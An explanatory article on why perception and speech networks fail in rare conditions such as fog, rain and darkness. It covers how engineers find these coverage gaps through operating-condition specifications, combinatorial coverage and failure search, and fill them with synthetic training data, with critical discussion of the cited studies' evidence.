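# Using synthetic training data to fill coverage gaps that make a neural network fail in a given environmental condition

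## What a coverage gap is and how it makes a network fail

A neural network that finds objects in camera images, or turns speech into text, learns its task from examples. It often fails in conditions that few of the examples showed, such as fog, darkness or background noise. One remedy is to make the missing examples on a computer by rendering whole scenes, generating them with a learned model, or altering real recordings so that they show another condition. These examples are called synthetic data.

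Real images of fog and rain are slow to collect, even for researchers who go looking for bad weather. For *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) drove a test car over 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December, and recorded 1.4 million frames (single video images). Only 2.3% of the frames showed fog and 1.6% rain, according to *Time to Shine* by Rothmeier, Huber and Knoll (2024). Snow was common on these winter drives. The supplement to the 2019 paper classes about 34% of a sample of frames as bad weather, far more than fog and rain can account for. Thick fog is even rarer in ordinary driving, and Bijelic and colleagues cite a figure of 0.01% for typical driving in North America.

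The public datasets used to train driving networks lean further towards fair weather. Rothmeier and colleagues list KITTI and Cityscapes, two long-used sets of European street scenes, as containing only clear weather. BDD100K, with 100,000 images from American roads, has 82.8% clear images and 0.2% with fog. *ACDC* (2021), which introduced a dataset of fog, rain, snow and night scenes, reports that 1,346 of 10,000 BDD100K images with pixel labels showed any of those four conditions when checked by hand.

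### How a network learns, and what it misses

A neural network contains millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the network an example, compares its output with the correct answer (the annotation), and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with more examples until the average loss over the dataset is low. If one frame in a hundred shows fog, nearly all of these shifts come from frames taken in clear air. A foggy frame that the network misreads changes the weights more than a clear frame it reads correctly, but foggy frames are so few that the network can finish training still relying on a cue that works in clear air and fails in fog.

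*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) describes such cues as shortcuts and gives the example of a classifier that misclassifies a cow because the cow is on a beach. A car detector might similarly come to depend on sharp outlines, which fog softens.

A coverage gap is a condition, or combination of conditions, that the network must handle but that is missing or rare in its training data. The network must handle the conditions in its operational design domain (ODD), which is the stated set of conditions its makers intend it to work in. Combinations matter because a dataset can contain many night frames and many rainy ones but almost no pedestrians at night in rain. Inputs that share a describable property, such as rain at night, form a subgroup, or slice.

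Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues (2025), in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, point out that gaps can occur at several levels. Foggy frames may be missing altogether, may contain hardly any cyclists, or may contain only cyclists who look alike. For example, in the dense fog of the bad-weather drives, Bijelic and colleagues annotated 1,841 cars but only 47 cyclists. Counting foggy frames alone would not reveal this shortage of cyclists.

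### Why the average hides the gap

Write o for a condition, such as clear air or fog, and p(o) for the share of all inputs that come from it. Write R(o) for the risk within the condition, meaning the average loss on inputs from o. If the loss is 1 for every missed object and 0 for every object found, R(o) is simply the miss rate. The total risk R is then a weighted sum over all conditions:

R = Σ p(o) · R(o)

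Suppose that fog makes up 1% of frames, that all frames contain about the same number of objects, and that a detector misses 5% of objects in clear air and 40% in fog. The average miss rate is 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 40% = 5.35%. Halving the miss rate in fog to 20% would be a large gain for people in the fog, but it would lower the average only to 5.15%. Lowering the clear-air miss rate from 5% to 4.8% would reduce the average by about the same amount.

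The share p(o) can also differ between training and use. If the first detector is used in a valley where 30% of frames are foggy, its average miss rate becomes 15.5%, although the network has not changed. The average over a mostly clear test set does not reveal this, so a rare condition needs its own score.

Moustafa and colleagues turn that into a requirement that performance in each condition o reach a set target with at least a set probability. A condition can fall short because the detector performs badly in it, or because the test set has too few examples to tell. Real test sets for bad weather are often this small. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, a set researchers use for testing in real fog, has 101 images.

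### The scores

An object detector draws boxes around what it identifies as cars or pedestrians and gives each box a confidence score. A box is correct if it has the right class and overlaps the annotated box enough. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the resulting precision-recall curve is the average precision (AP) for one class. The mean over all classes is the mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1, with higher being better. The variant mAP50 requires an IoU of at least 0.5, while a stricter variant averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so scores from the two are not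 comparable. Many papers multiply these scores by 100, and a "point" then means one hundredth on the original scale.

The false negative rate is the share of real objects that the detector misses at a fixed confidence threshold, or one minus recall. It is often the more useful measure for a vehicle that must not hit anybody.

Some networks label every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes. For each class, the intersection over union is the number of pixels that have that class in both the output and the annotation, divided by the number that have it in at least one of them. The average over classes is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which also ranges from 0 to 1. Speech recognisers are usually scored by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. Lower is better, and the rate can exceed 100% because inserted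 words count as errors.

### How much current detectors lose

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC without further training. Three belong to YOLO, a family of fast detectors. The other two were Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR, which uses a transformer. The table gives the smallest and largest losses in mAP50 among the five detectors, each relative to the detector's own score on clear BDD100K images. For single classes, it gives the loss in AP at the same threshold.

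| Condition | Test images | All four classes | Cars | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 490 | 0–3% | 0–11% | 9–13% |
| Rain | 1,661 | 19–35% | 6–15% | 21–27% |
| Snow | 496 | 16–24% | 0–0.5% | 1–11% |
| Night | 487 | 50–63% | 22–34% | 35–49% |

These are relative losses. One of the YOLO detectors fell from 0.682 in clear daylight to 0.317 at night, a loss of 36.5 points, or 54% of its daylight score.

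The column for all four classes is less reliable because it gives cars, people, buses and trucks equal weight, and the night images contain only 22 trucks. All three YOLO detectors found 5 of the 22, and one truck more or less would shift their recall by 4.5 points. The loss in snow also comes almost wholly from buses and trucks. Cars and people are far more numerous, so their columns give firmer evidence that darkness lowered these detectors' scores by between a fifth and a half.

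Surprisingly, fog looks harmless in this test. This is again partly due to averaging, because scores for people fell by 9 to 13% while the score for buses, of which the foggy images contain 23, rose. The comparison is also flawed because the clear and foggy images come from different datasets, with different roads and traffic. Bijelic and colleagues had the same problem. Their camera-only detector, trained only on clear weather, scored an AP of 85.4 for easily visible cars in clear air and 87.9 in dense fog. They explain that scenes can become simpler in bad weather because there are fewer vehicles on the road and they are farther apart, so fewer cars are hidden behind others.

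A cleaner comparison needs the same scene in both kinds of weather. For the detection of small drones, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Clear Skies*, rendered identical flights, camera positions and streets in clear and in bad weather. Each bad-weather frame has a clear counterpart with the same drone pose and background, so a difference in score between the two cannot come from a change of scene. However, the weather is simulated, and a drone against a city skyline is a different target from a car twenty metres ahead. The test by Mahin and colleagues did not pair scenes in this way, so its near-zero loss in fog is weak evidence that fog is harmless to detection.

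### Three causes of failure that look alike

A low score in fog or at night can have several causes. The training data may lack examples of the condition, which is a coverage gap. The network or training method may be unable to learn the task from any number of examples, for instance because the network is too small. The condition may also have removed the signal before it reached the network, which is information loss. Added training data can be expected to help only when the cause is a coverage gap.

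Lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, shows information loss most clearly. In dense fog, droplets scatter the pulse back before it reaches the target, so the sensor records a point inside the fog and, according to Bijelic and colleagues, loses all information on the target point. Their lidar-only detector's AP for easily visible cars fell from 73.5 in clear air to 29.0 in dense fog. The detector had trained only on clear weather, so training on fog might recover some of that loss, but no training set can restore information from a pulse that never reached the target. Cameras similarly lose contrast with distance in fog.

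Metzen and colleagues offer a formal way to separate information loss from avoidable error. They take the network's risk in a subgroup and subtract the baseline risk, which is the risk even an ideal predictor would have on the same inputs. The remainder is avoidable error, but it combines errors caused by missing examples with errors caused by a poor network. Nobody can measure the baseline directly, so they choose subgroups in which every image plainly belongs to one class and assume the baseline is close to zero. This assumption is reasonable for a minivan against an unusual background, but much less so for a pedestrian in thick fog, because the fog may have hidden the pedestrian completely.

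A more practical test is to train on real examples from the condition and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns. *BDD100K* (2018) reports a detector trained on 30,000 daytime images that scored an AP of 30.6 by day and 23.6 on images from other times. A detector trained on 30,000 of those other images scored 25.3 on them. Training in the right condition recovered 1.7 points of the 7.0-point difference, or about a quarter. The rest may come from lost signal, harder scenes or the way the detector learns, and the experiment does not separate these causes. It also replaced daytime images with dark ones instead of adding dark ones to the set, so it does not show how much a mixture would gain. Even so, the result is a reason not to attribute the whole drop at night to missing examples.

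### The repair loop and the disputes about it

When a network fails because it lacks training examples, engineers can repair it through a loop that Moustafa and colleagues describe as a concept. They test the trained network in each condition against written targets to find the gap, generate synthetic examples of the conditions where it falls short, and retrain it on these together with the real data. Then they test again, and repeat the loop if the network still misses a target. The annotations must remain correct after an image or recording has been changed, which is called label preservation. For example, if added fog completely hides a car but the box around it remains, the network learns to report cars that are not visible. The new test must also include clear air, because added data can make earlier results worse, an effect known as negative transfer.

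Researchers disagree about almost every step of finding and filling a coverage gap. Some find gaps from a written description of the operating conditions, others from the network's errors. Some compute fog or noise from physical models and add it to real recordings, while others generate the scene with learned models. Still others doubt that making data is the best use of the effort, and prefer to collect real examples, train first on much broader data, or add sensors that the weather affects less. These choices reflect disputes about evidence: whether a gain on synthetic fog carries over to real fog, whether examples need to look real or only vary widely, and whether a test on synthetic data can show that a gap is closed, given that the network may have learned only the quirks of the generator.

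## Finding gaps from a written description of the operating conditions

Testing a detector can reveal weaknesses only in conditions that the test set contains. If neither the training images nor the test images show snow at night, errors in that condition will not appear until the detector is in use, when it may miss a person. Safety engineers therefore list the conditions the system must handle, count how many examples of each the data contain, and add data for the missing conditions before the system goes on the road.

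Older ways of testing software do little to find these gaps. Life-critical aviation software must pass tests that exercise every condition and decision in its code. But Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that even perfect coverage of the code shows little about how the software responds to rare inputs. A neural network runs nearly the same code on an image of a foggy road as on a clear one, so a single image exercises most of it. NIST, the US standards institute, makes the same case in *Autonomous Systems Assurance* (2016), which lists lighting, rain and fog among the conditions a self-driving car must handle. Elsewhere, NIST suggests that measuring coverage of the inputs may be the only way to judge whether an autonomous system has been tested adequately.

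### Operating conditions as variables

The ODD must be written as variables with allowed values before anyone can count coverage. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), specifies a hierarchy of such variables for automated driving and a format for writing them down. Moustafa and colleagues give a small example for pedestrian detection: time of day from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., weather that is sunny, cloudy or rainy, and a range of distances to the pedestrian. One value for each variable, such as 4 p.m., rainy and 20 metres, makes one point in the ODD.

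A system with this ODD has no coverage gap in fog, because its makers did not design it to operate in fog. Instead, it needs a way to detect fog and fall back to a safe state.

A description of the operating conditions needs the relations among variables as well as their allowed ranges, because some values rule out others. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) separates the taxonomy, which lists the variables and their ranges, from the ontology, which describes the relations among them. In one of its examples, an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. Without such relations, an engineer would count impossible combinations as gaps and might generate synthetic data to fill them.

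The list should also include the conditions that make a system fail. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles* (2022), covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards from insufficient specification or performance, even when no part has broken. A triggering condition is a specific condition in a driving scenario that makes the system react in a way that may lead to a hazardous event. FAME's glossary entry *Triggering condition* (2024) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway.

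Moustafa and colleagues define a triggering condition for a given network as one in which the network's probability of error exceeds a set threshold. Fog can therefore be a triggering condition for one detector but not for another.

### From a written target to new training images

The method of Moustafa and colleagues, who work at Bosch and the University of Kassel, has two stages. It starts with a trained detector, its training data and a written target for each region of the ODD. In the first stage, engineers build test sets that match those regions, with synthetic images where real ones are missing. They score the detector in each region and apply a pass rule:

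P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α

Here s is the detector's performance in condition o, τ is the required level, and 1 − α is the required confidence. The true performance is unknown, so the engineers describe its possible values with a probability distribution, which they update with the test results.

Suppose the target is a recall of at least 0.9 with 95% confidence, and we assume before the test that every value of recall is equally likely. A detector that finds 19 of 20 pedestrians in fog has a measured recall of 0.95, but the probability that its true recall reaches 0.9 is only about 64%. It misses the target because there is too little evidence, which Moustafa and colleagues call a data gap, and more test images would settle the question. If it finds 190 of 200, the measured recall is the same, but the probability rises to about 99% and it passes. If it finds only 150 of 200, the probability is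 close to zero, so the engineers have confirmed a performance gap and need to fix the detector.

Engineers then examine smaller subgroups within the failing region. They use sensitivity analysis and measures of the network's uncertainty to judge whether missing training examples are the cause. The second stage is the repair loop, in which they generate images, retrain the network and test it again. The results may also lead them to revise the requirements. Moustafa and colleagues want to combine this with active learning, which selects new examples where the network is least certain. Engineers would use the written requirements to determine which mistakes are dangerous, because they could not determine this from the network's uncertainty alone.

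The paper describes a concept and reports no experiment. It claims that the approach sets a new state of the art, but it doesn't present a detector, measure a gap or show a gain after retraining. It supports the concept only with reasoning for each step and earlier work on some of the parts.

### Counting combinations

An operational design domain (ODD) contains too many points to test each one separately, so Moustafa and colleagues borrow combinatorial testing from software engineering. Software testers have found that a limited number of interactions among components causes nearly all failures, so they can test small combinations of values thoroughly without testing every complete configuration.

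Combinatorial coverage applies the same idea to a dataset. Choose a number t of variables to consider together. Let Uᵗ be the set of all valid combinations of values for any t variables, and Dᵗ the set of those that appear in the data. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the coverage as

CCᵗ = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

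where the bars mean the number of members in a set.

For example, four kinds of weather (clear, rain, fog and snow), three times of day (day, dusk and night) and three road types (city, country and motorway) make 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 complete combinations, or cells. For t = 2, they make 12 pairs of weather and time, 12 of weather and road, and 9 of time and road, 33 in all. If the data include no fog or snow at night on any road type, six cells are empty. Coverage is then 30 of 36 cells (83%) and 31 of 33 pairs (94%). The missing combinations may be among the most dangerous, and engineers can't tell this from either percentage, so they also need the list of empty cells.

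Pairs keep the count manageable, since ten variables with four values each make 1,048,576 cells but only 720 pairs. However, a dataset can cover every pair and still miss most cells. In the example of 36 cells, 12 well-chosen ones contain all 33 pairs. A dataset might include pedestrians at night, pedestrians in rain, and rain at night, but no pedestrians in rain at night. Moustafa and colleagues would therefore raise t only for combinations that matter most to safety.

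It is hard to list every valid combination of conditions for a real environment. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure that compares two datasets instead. It is the share of combinations in data from the place of use that never occur in the training data. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) gives an example using images of aircraft from northern and southern California. The southern images contained 88% of the combinations found in the north, and the northern images contained 98% of those found in the south. A model trained on the southern images did worse in the north, while a model trained on the northern images showed no such drop in the south. The coverage figures predicted the direction of the loss, but one pair of regions is weak evidence for a general rule.

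### Whether coverage predicts performance

Cody and colleagues ran a more detailed test on handwritten digits. They trained a classifier on 9,000 upright images and tested it on images rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four variables: the digit, whether that digit was in a group with closed loops, the density of ink, and the image's region in a map of images produced by a second network. An image counted as uncovered if at least one of its six pairs of values never occurred among the upright images.

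| Rotation | Accuracy, all images | Pairs missing from upright data | Uncovered images | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 2% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 4% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 17% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 21% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 32% | 21% | 9% |

At every angle the classifier did worse on uncovered images, so the missing pairs did mark harder cases. But the share of missing pairs barely changed as accuracy collapsed. Cody and colleagues claim a correlation based on the reverse measure, the share of pairs in the upright data that no rotated image contains, which rose from 4% to 28%. This measures training data with no counterpart in the test data, which is the opposite of a coverage gap. The share of uncovered images tracks the drop in accuracy better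 because it accounts for how often a missing pair occurs.

Even so, a full cell did not guarantee good performance. At 90 degrees, the classifier recognised only 21% of the covered images, and these images accounted for about two thirds of all its errors. For a detector used in fog, a cell labelled "fog, night, city" may therefore contain plenty of images and still need its own performance test. The pass rule of Moustafa and colleagues provides this test, so their method does not depend on counting alone.

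Filling cells can also fail to improve accuracy. When Cody and colleagues continued the classifier's training on uncovered images alone, its average accuracy at 60, 75 and 90 degrees did not improve. Adding 50 or 100 such images to a random sample gave a worse result than the random sample alone. Images from the regions of the map around the uncovered ones did help. The team measured average accuracy, which does not show whether the classifier improved on the rare images themselves. Lanus, Lee and Freeman cite a different experiment, in which retraining on a few images chosen because they contained missing combinations worked better than retraining on the same number of random images. On this evidence, engineers who fill a gap have reason to include ordinary examples and neighbouring conditions as well.

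A broader training set gave a clearer gain. Cody and colleagues compared a classifier trained on images at 15 degrees with one trained at 0, 15 and 30 degrees, and tested both at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. With the broader set, the number of uncovered test images fell from 1,337 to 232 out of 30,000, and overall accuracy rose from about 73% to 85%. But the broader set also had a third more images and included one of the test angles, 30 degrees, so better coverage may explain only part of the improvement.

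### How many test images a cell needs

The pass rule requires more independent images in each cell than one might expect. If a detector fails on a share p of images, the probability of no failure in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 60, this probability is 5% when p is 4.9%. A test with 60 images and no failures therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 5%.

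To lower the bound to 1%, the engineers need 299 images per cell without a failure, or 10,764 images for all 36 cells in the example. The 101 images of the Foggy Driving test set would bound the failure rate only near 3%, even if they all counted as one cell and the detector made no mistakes. Consecutive video frames show the same street, cars and fog, so sixty frames from one drive count as far fewer than sixty independent tests.

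### Deriving conditions and coverage from recordings

Several recent methods try to reduce the manual work. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, derive the ODD itself from recorded data. They place a bell-shaped function αᵢ on each recorded state, equal to 1 at that state and falling towards 0 with distance. They combine these functions into a single score:

α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

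A new condition x belongs to the ODD if its score passes a threshold. The threshold is set on held-out recordings so that at most a chosen share of new states from the same source falls outside the ODD.

The team tested the method on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose operational design domains (ODDs) were known, using 622,110 recorded states for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. With a chosen share of 10%, over 99% of the test points that the method accepted lay inside the known ODD. However, it accepted only 59% of the points inside the ODD for vertical manoeuvres and 46% for horizontal ones, because the recordings didn't cover large parts of the ODD. These percentages depend on how the team drew its test points. The shortfall is useful for finding gaps, because points inside the written ODD but far from any recording show where data are missing.

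However, the method cannot replace the written ODD. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived ODD omits valid conditions that nobody recorded and includes unsafe conditions that somebody did. An engineer who used the derived ODD as the requirement would miss the coverage gaps, because conditions missing from the recorded data would also be missing from the requirement.

Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, directly compare a defined ODD with a recorded one. To plan a truck dataset for the German city of Darmstadt, they took the satellite-navigation positions stored in existing driving datasets and looked up the surrounding roads in OpenStreetMap, a public, volunteer-maintained map. They found four roundabouts in the recordings of nuScenes, a widely used urban dataset from Boston and Singapore, and ten in those of the truck dataset TruckScenes, compared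 with 33 that trucks can use within 10 km of central Darmstadt. They also located 49 tram crossings for future recordings. They plan to fill the gap by collecting real driving data in Darmstadt.

Labelling the content of each scene is slower. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) used 90,000 short driving scenes from the robotics company Nuro. A mostly automated program labelled 10,000 of them for 68 kinds of traffic conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path. The team trained a large vision-language model on some of these labelled scenes, used it to label the other 80,000, and then trained a much smaller network, also called SCOUT, on the model's labels. The smaller network takes as input features that the car's perception system has already computed.

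On 2,000 test scenes, SCOUT reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the large model. It took 7.3 seconds per scene instead of 69.4. Its average precision was 0.82, so roughly one positive label in five is wrong, and a cell with three reported examples may contain no real ones. The labels cover traffic conflicts but not weather. Engineers could train a similar network to label fog or glare, but Yildiz and colleagues did not test that.

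### Coarse labels, too many cells and missing variables

Weather is one of the harder conditions to count in a dataset. Kroth and colleagues note that existing datasets rarely annotate the exact environmental conditions and at best give a general indication. They propose looking up past weather from Open-Meteo, a public service, but its values come from meteorological models and may differ from the actual weather during the drive. Even a correct label can be too broad. "Rainy" covers both drizzle and a downpour, and 6 p.m. in Germany is light in June and dark in December. Engineers can instead record physical quantities, such as visibility in metres or the height of the sun. These are often known exactly for synthetic images, because someone chose them, but may be impossible to recover for old recordings.

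Splitting each of three variables into twice as many values makes eight times as many cells. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) treats this growth formally and points out that physical constraints and deliberate simplification can reduce the number of states that differ for the system. It also builds on the Good-Turing estimate, a statistical method that, in its simplest form, uses the share of observations whose category has occurred exactly once to estimate the probability that the next observation belongs to a new category. If 30 of 1,000 independent drives each show a combination that no other drive shows, the chance that the next drive brings a new combination is about 3%. Engineers can therefore estimate the total probability of the empty cells without visiting them all. The estimate assumes that future drives resemble past ones, and even a very improbable combination can be deadly.

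A variable missing from the list is a more serious problem, since no count will show a gap in it. In the digit experiment, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared when Cody and colleagues left out the variable for the region in the map. The other three variables barely changed as the images turned. *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (Wan, 2025) says that no mature method yet exists for identifying triggering conditions systematically. Yet according to ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*, the goal of ISO 21448 includes showing that unknown unsafe scenarios are sufficiently unlikely, as well as showing safe behaviour in known ones.

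A written list of operating conditions can be revised, and experiments can help show which variables belong on it. Lanus, Lee and Freeman left some values of a variable out of a model's training images of aircraft, then compared its performance on the included and omitted values. Omitting some types of landscape or hours of the day had a statistically clear effect on the F1 score. The effect of season was uncertain, and they found no effect for the camera's viewing angle. The experiment requires a recorded value of the variable for every image, so it can rank variables that engineers already suspect but cannot identify new ones.

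## Finding gaps from the network's own failures

A list of operating conditions shows which examples are missing from the training data, but not which of them would improve the network. Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on clear daytime images, without snow or darkness, and only darkness made the detectors much worse at finding cars. An engineer who looked only at coverage would have found both conditions missing and might have spent half the budget on images of cars in snow, which the detectors could already find. A network can also perform poorly in a condition that its training data cover, as Cody and colleagues found with rotated digits.

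Some researchers therefore test the network first, find where it fails, and make synthetic data for those cases.

### Searching a scene generator for failures

*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes an early version of this loop, built around a simple scene generator that pastes pictures of one to three cars onto a picture of a road. The generator makes each image from fourteen values, which include the choice of road, the cars' positions, and the brightness and contrast. Because the program places the cars, it can compute the correct bounding boxes, and nobody has to annotate the images.

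The program picks a set of values, renders the image and runs the detector on it. If precision or recall on that image is below 0.75, the program keeps the image as a counterexample and records its properties in an error table. Once there are enough counterexamples, the engineers add them to the training set, retrain the detector and begin again.

The error table helps reveal what the failures have in common. Among 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a white car driving away on a forest road while the other cars faced the camera. The program can then search near the settings that recur most often. Searching this way, it found 329 failures in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 when it picked settings at random.

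The detector, a small network called SqueezeDet, was trained on 1,500 random images and reached 98% precision and recall on 750 others. Yet the search found hundreds of images on which the detector's precision was only 37 to 74%. These images came from the same generator as the training data, which supports the claim that hard inputs need not come from a missing condition. However, 1,500 images cannot contain every combination of fourteen values, so some failures may still reflect missing combinations.

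Adding 750 counterexamples to the training set raised precision on other counterexamples by 14 to 16 points on average, depending on the search method. Cropping, flipping and blurring existing images raised it by 4.9 points. The comparison favors the method because the original detector had failed on all the test images, so a retrained detector that made just as many mistakes on different images would also have scored higher. Dreossi and colleagues also did not try adding 750 ordinary new images from the generator, so part of the gain may come from new data of any kind. On the original random test set, which does not have this bias, precision rose from 98.5% to at most 99.7% over three rounds, though there was little room for improvement.

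Finding the counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth after more than 50. They treat this growing difficulty as an informal measure of assurance. The measure applies only to scenes the generator can produce, which did not include fog or rain. The later repairs also partly undid the earlier ones. Precision on the first round's counterexamples reached 86% after the second round but fell to between 71 and 84% after the third. The team did not test on real images.

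### Grouping failures among real test images

Subgroup discovery starts from real, annotated test images. A program passes each image through a network and records the activity of a late layer as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar images get similar embeddings. The program then groups high-error images with similar embeddings, and a person or software has to describe each group in words.

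Metzen and colleagues describe two such methods, both from 2022. Spotlight uses the tested network's own embeddings to group its errors, and a person then has to describe what each group has in common. Domino uses embeddings from CLIP, a network that places images and sentences in the same space, so it can find a phrase close to a group, such as "street at night". The phrase is a hypothesis about what causes the errors, since the images may also share something else.

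Another tool, HUDD, clusters failing images by how much each neuron contributed to the network's output. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) gives an example with a network that estimates where a person is looking. In some clusters the pupil was barely visible, while in others the gaze direction was almost exactly on the border between two output classes.

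According to *HUDD* (2022), a cluster of failures that reveals an incomplete training set calls for more training, while borderline cases may call for other technical measures. A cluster of failures therefore does not always indicate a coverage gap. In fog, for example, a cluster of missed pedestrians may contain people whom the camera could not see at all.

### Recreating real failures in a simulator

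Failures can also share a property by coincidence. If every picture of a driver that the network gets wrong shows blue eyes and a turned head, the eye colour may have nothing to do with the error. A property explains little if it is just as common among the images that the network gets right. The error table of Dreossi and colleagues cannot be used to check this, because it lists only failures.

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, address this by generating both kinds of image. They worked on networks that read a driver's head position or facial features from a camera inside the car. Their method, SEDE, has four steps:

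1. HUDD clusters the real images on which the network fails.
2. For each cluster, a search program varies the settings of a face simulator, such as the angle of the head and the position of the lamp. It looks for varied images that resemble the cluster inside the network and also fail, then for similar images that pass.
3. A rule-learning program compares the failing and passing images and writes a rule in terms of the settings, for example a head turned by more than 60 degrees with an illumination angle above 45 degrees.
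4. The simulator generates more images that fit the rule, and the engineers retrain the network on them together with all the real training images and 5% of the earlier simulated ones.

The rules marked out regions where accuracy dropped by up to 80%, and retraining raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. For the two networks that classified head position, all 500 real test images showed the same person, so a gain on those images might not hold for other drivers. The search is also slow. Its first stage took 40 hours with a simple simulator and 200 hours with a more detailed one.

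SEDE can find only causes that the simulator can vary. If the simulator has no setting for fog, SEDE cannot produce a rule about fog, even if fog caused every failure in the cluster.

### Probing named subgroups with generated images

Real test sets often contain too few rare cases to cluster. Metzen and colleagues instead define the subgroups in advance and generate test images of them. Their method, PromptAttack, puts the values of a set of variables into a sentence and gives it to a text-to-image model. For minivans, the variables were viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, whose combinations gave 18,720 subgroups. The team used combinatorial testing to choose 1,230 subgroups that together covered the combinations of values for any three variables, and generated 16 images for each. They then ranked these subgroups by the median probability that a classifier gave to a particular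 wrong class.

One failure that Metzen and colleagues found involved images of a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. A classifier labelled 300 of 1,000 such images as snowplows. They suggest that snowplows are more often orange than minivans are and more often photographed in snowy forests, while a view from behind hides the fact that there is no blade. Changing only one property of an ordinary minivan image, such as its colour or the weather, did not cause a misclassification, so a test that varied only the weather would have missed this failure.

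The team also tested whether PromptAttack could find a known error. They planted one in one of 100 subgroups of car images and checked how highly the method ranked it. With 16 images per subgroup, the ranking was already close to the best possible.

A text prompt gives poor control over the exact size or angle of an object in a generated image. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023), in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, chained several image models to set a car's colour, angle, size and position separately and then fill in the background. In a foggy beach scene, one detector labelled a purple SUV as a bus in all 16 versions of the background. When the team made the car larger, the detector got 13 of the 16 right. In a foggy street, it labelled a purple coupé as a suitcase in all 16 versions, and turning the car by ten degrees corrected every one.

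It is hard to decide what data to make from such narrow failures. Training on images of one purple coupé at one angle might fix that error but leave many similar ones. Neither study retrained a network on its generated images, so neither shows that doing so can fix the failures it found.

### A weak spot in rain, followed through to retraining

In *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations*, Hammam, Krishnaswami Sreedhar and colleagues (2024) retrained their networks and tested them on real rain. Their strategy, developed at the company neurocat, starts with testing a network to find the conditions where it performs poorly. The engineers then choose an image alteration that imitates such a condition, tune settings such as raindrop size, and train the network on a mixture of original and altered images.

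The detector in their main experiment was a Faster R-CNN trained on 2,000 clear-weather images from the Zenseact Open Dataset, a large collection of road scenes. They tested it on 1,000 other clear images and 1,000 images tagged as rainy. For comparison, they trained a version whose only augmentation was flipping images left to right. The last version processed each original image in the same batch as three rainy copies of it.

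| Training data | mAP, clear | mAP, rain | Difference | Objects missed in rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 0.245 | 0.221 | 0.024 | 45.0% |
| With flipped images | 0.257 | 0.233 | 0.024 | 43.9% |
| With flipped and rainy images | 0.259 | 0.237 | 0.022 | 43.4% |
| With rainy versions in the same batch | 0.263 | 0.239 | 0.024 | 43.2% |

The best version improved mAP in real rain by 8%, but flipping alone, which adds no rain, achieved two thirds of that gain. Scores in clear weather rose by the same amount, so the difference between clear and rainy images was 0.024 before and after. On these figures, the synthetic rain made the detector slightly better in general but did not close a gap specific to rain. The differences are small, and the results table includes no measure of spread across repeated runs.

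A second experiment, in which a network labelled every pixel, had a very different result. Training with synthetic rain raised mIoU on real rain images from 0.374 to 0.536, but caused serious negative transfer, lowering mIoU on clear images from 0.728 to 0.648. The training data also included 300 images from ACDC, the dataset that the rain test images came from. If the original network was not trained on those 300 images, they may account for part of the gain.

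### Testing whether the condition causes the failure

The clear and rainy images in the detector experiment showed different scenes, so even the original difference of 0.024 may have come from the roads or traffic. Hammam and colleagues also found that the "rainy" tag covered both downpours and merely wet roads. Night images raise the same problem, since they differ from daytime images in pedestrian numbers, traffic and location as well as light.

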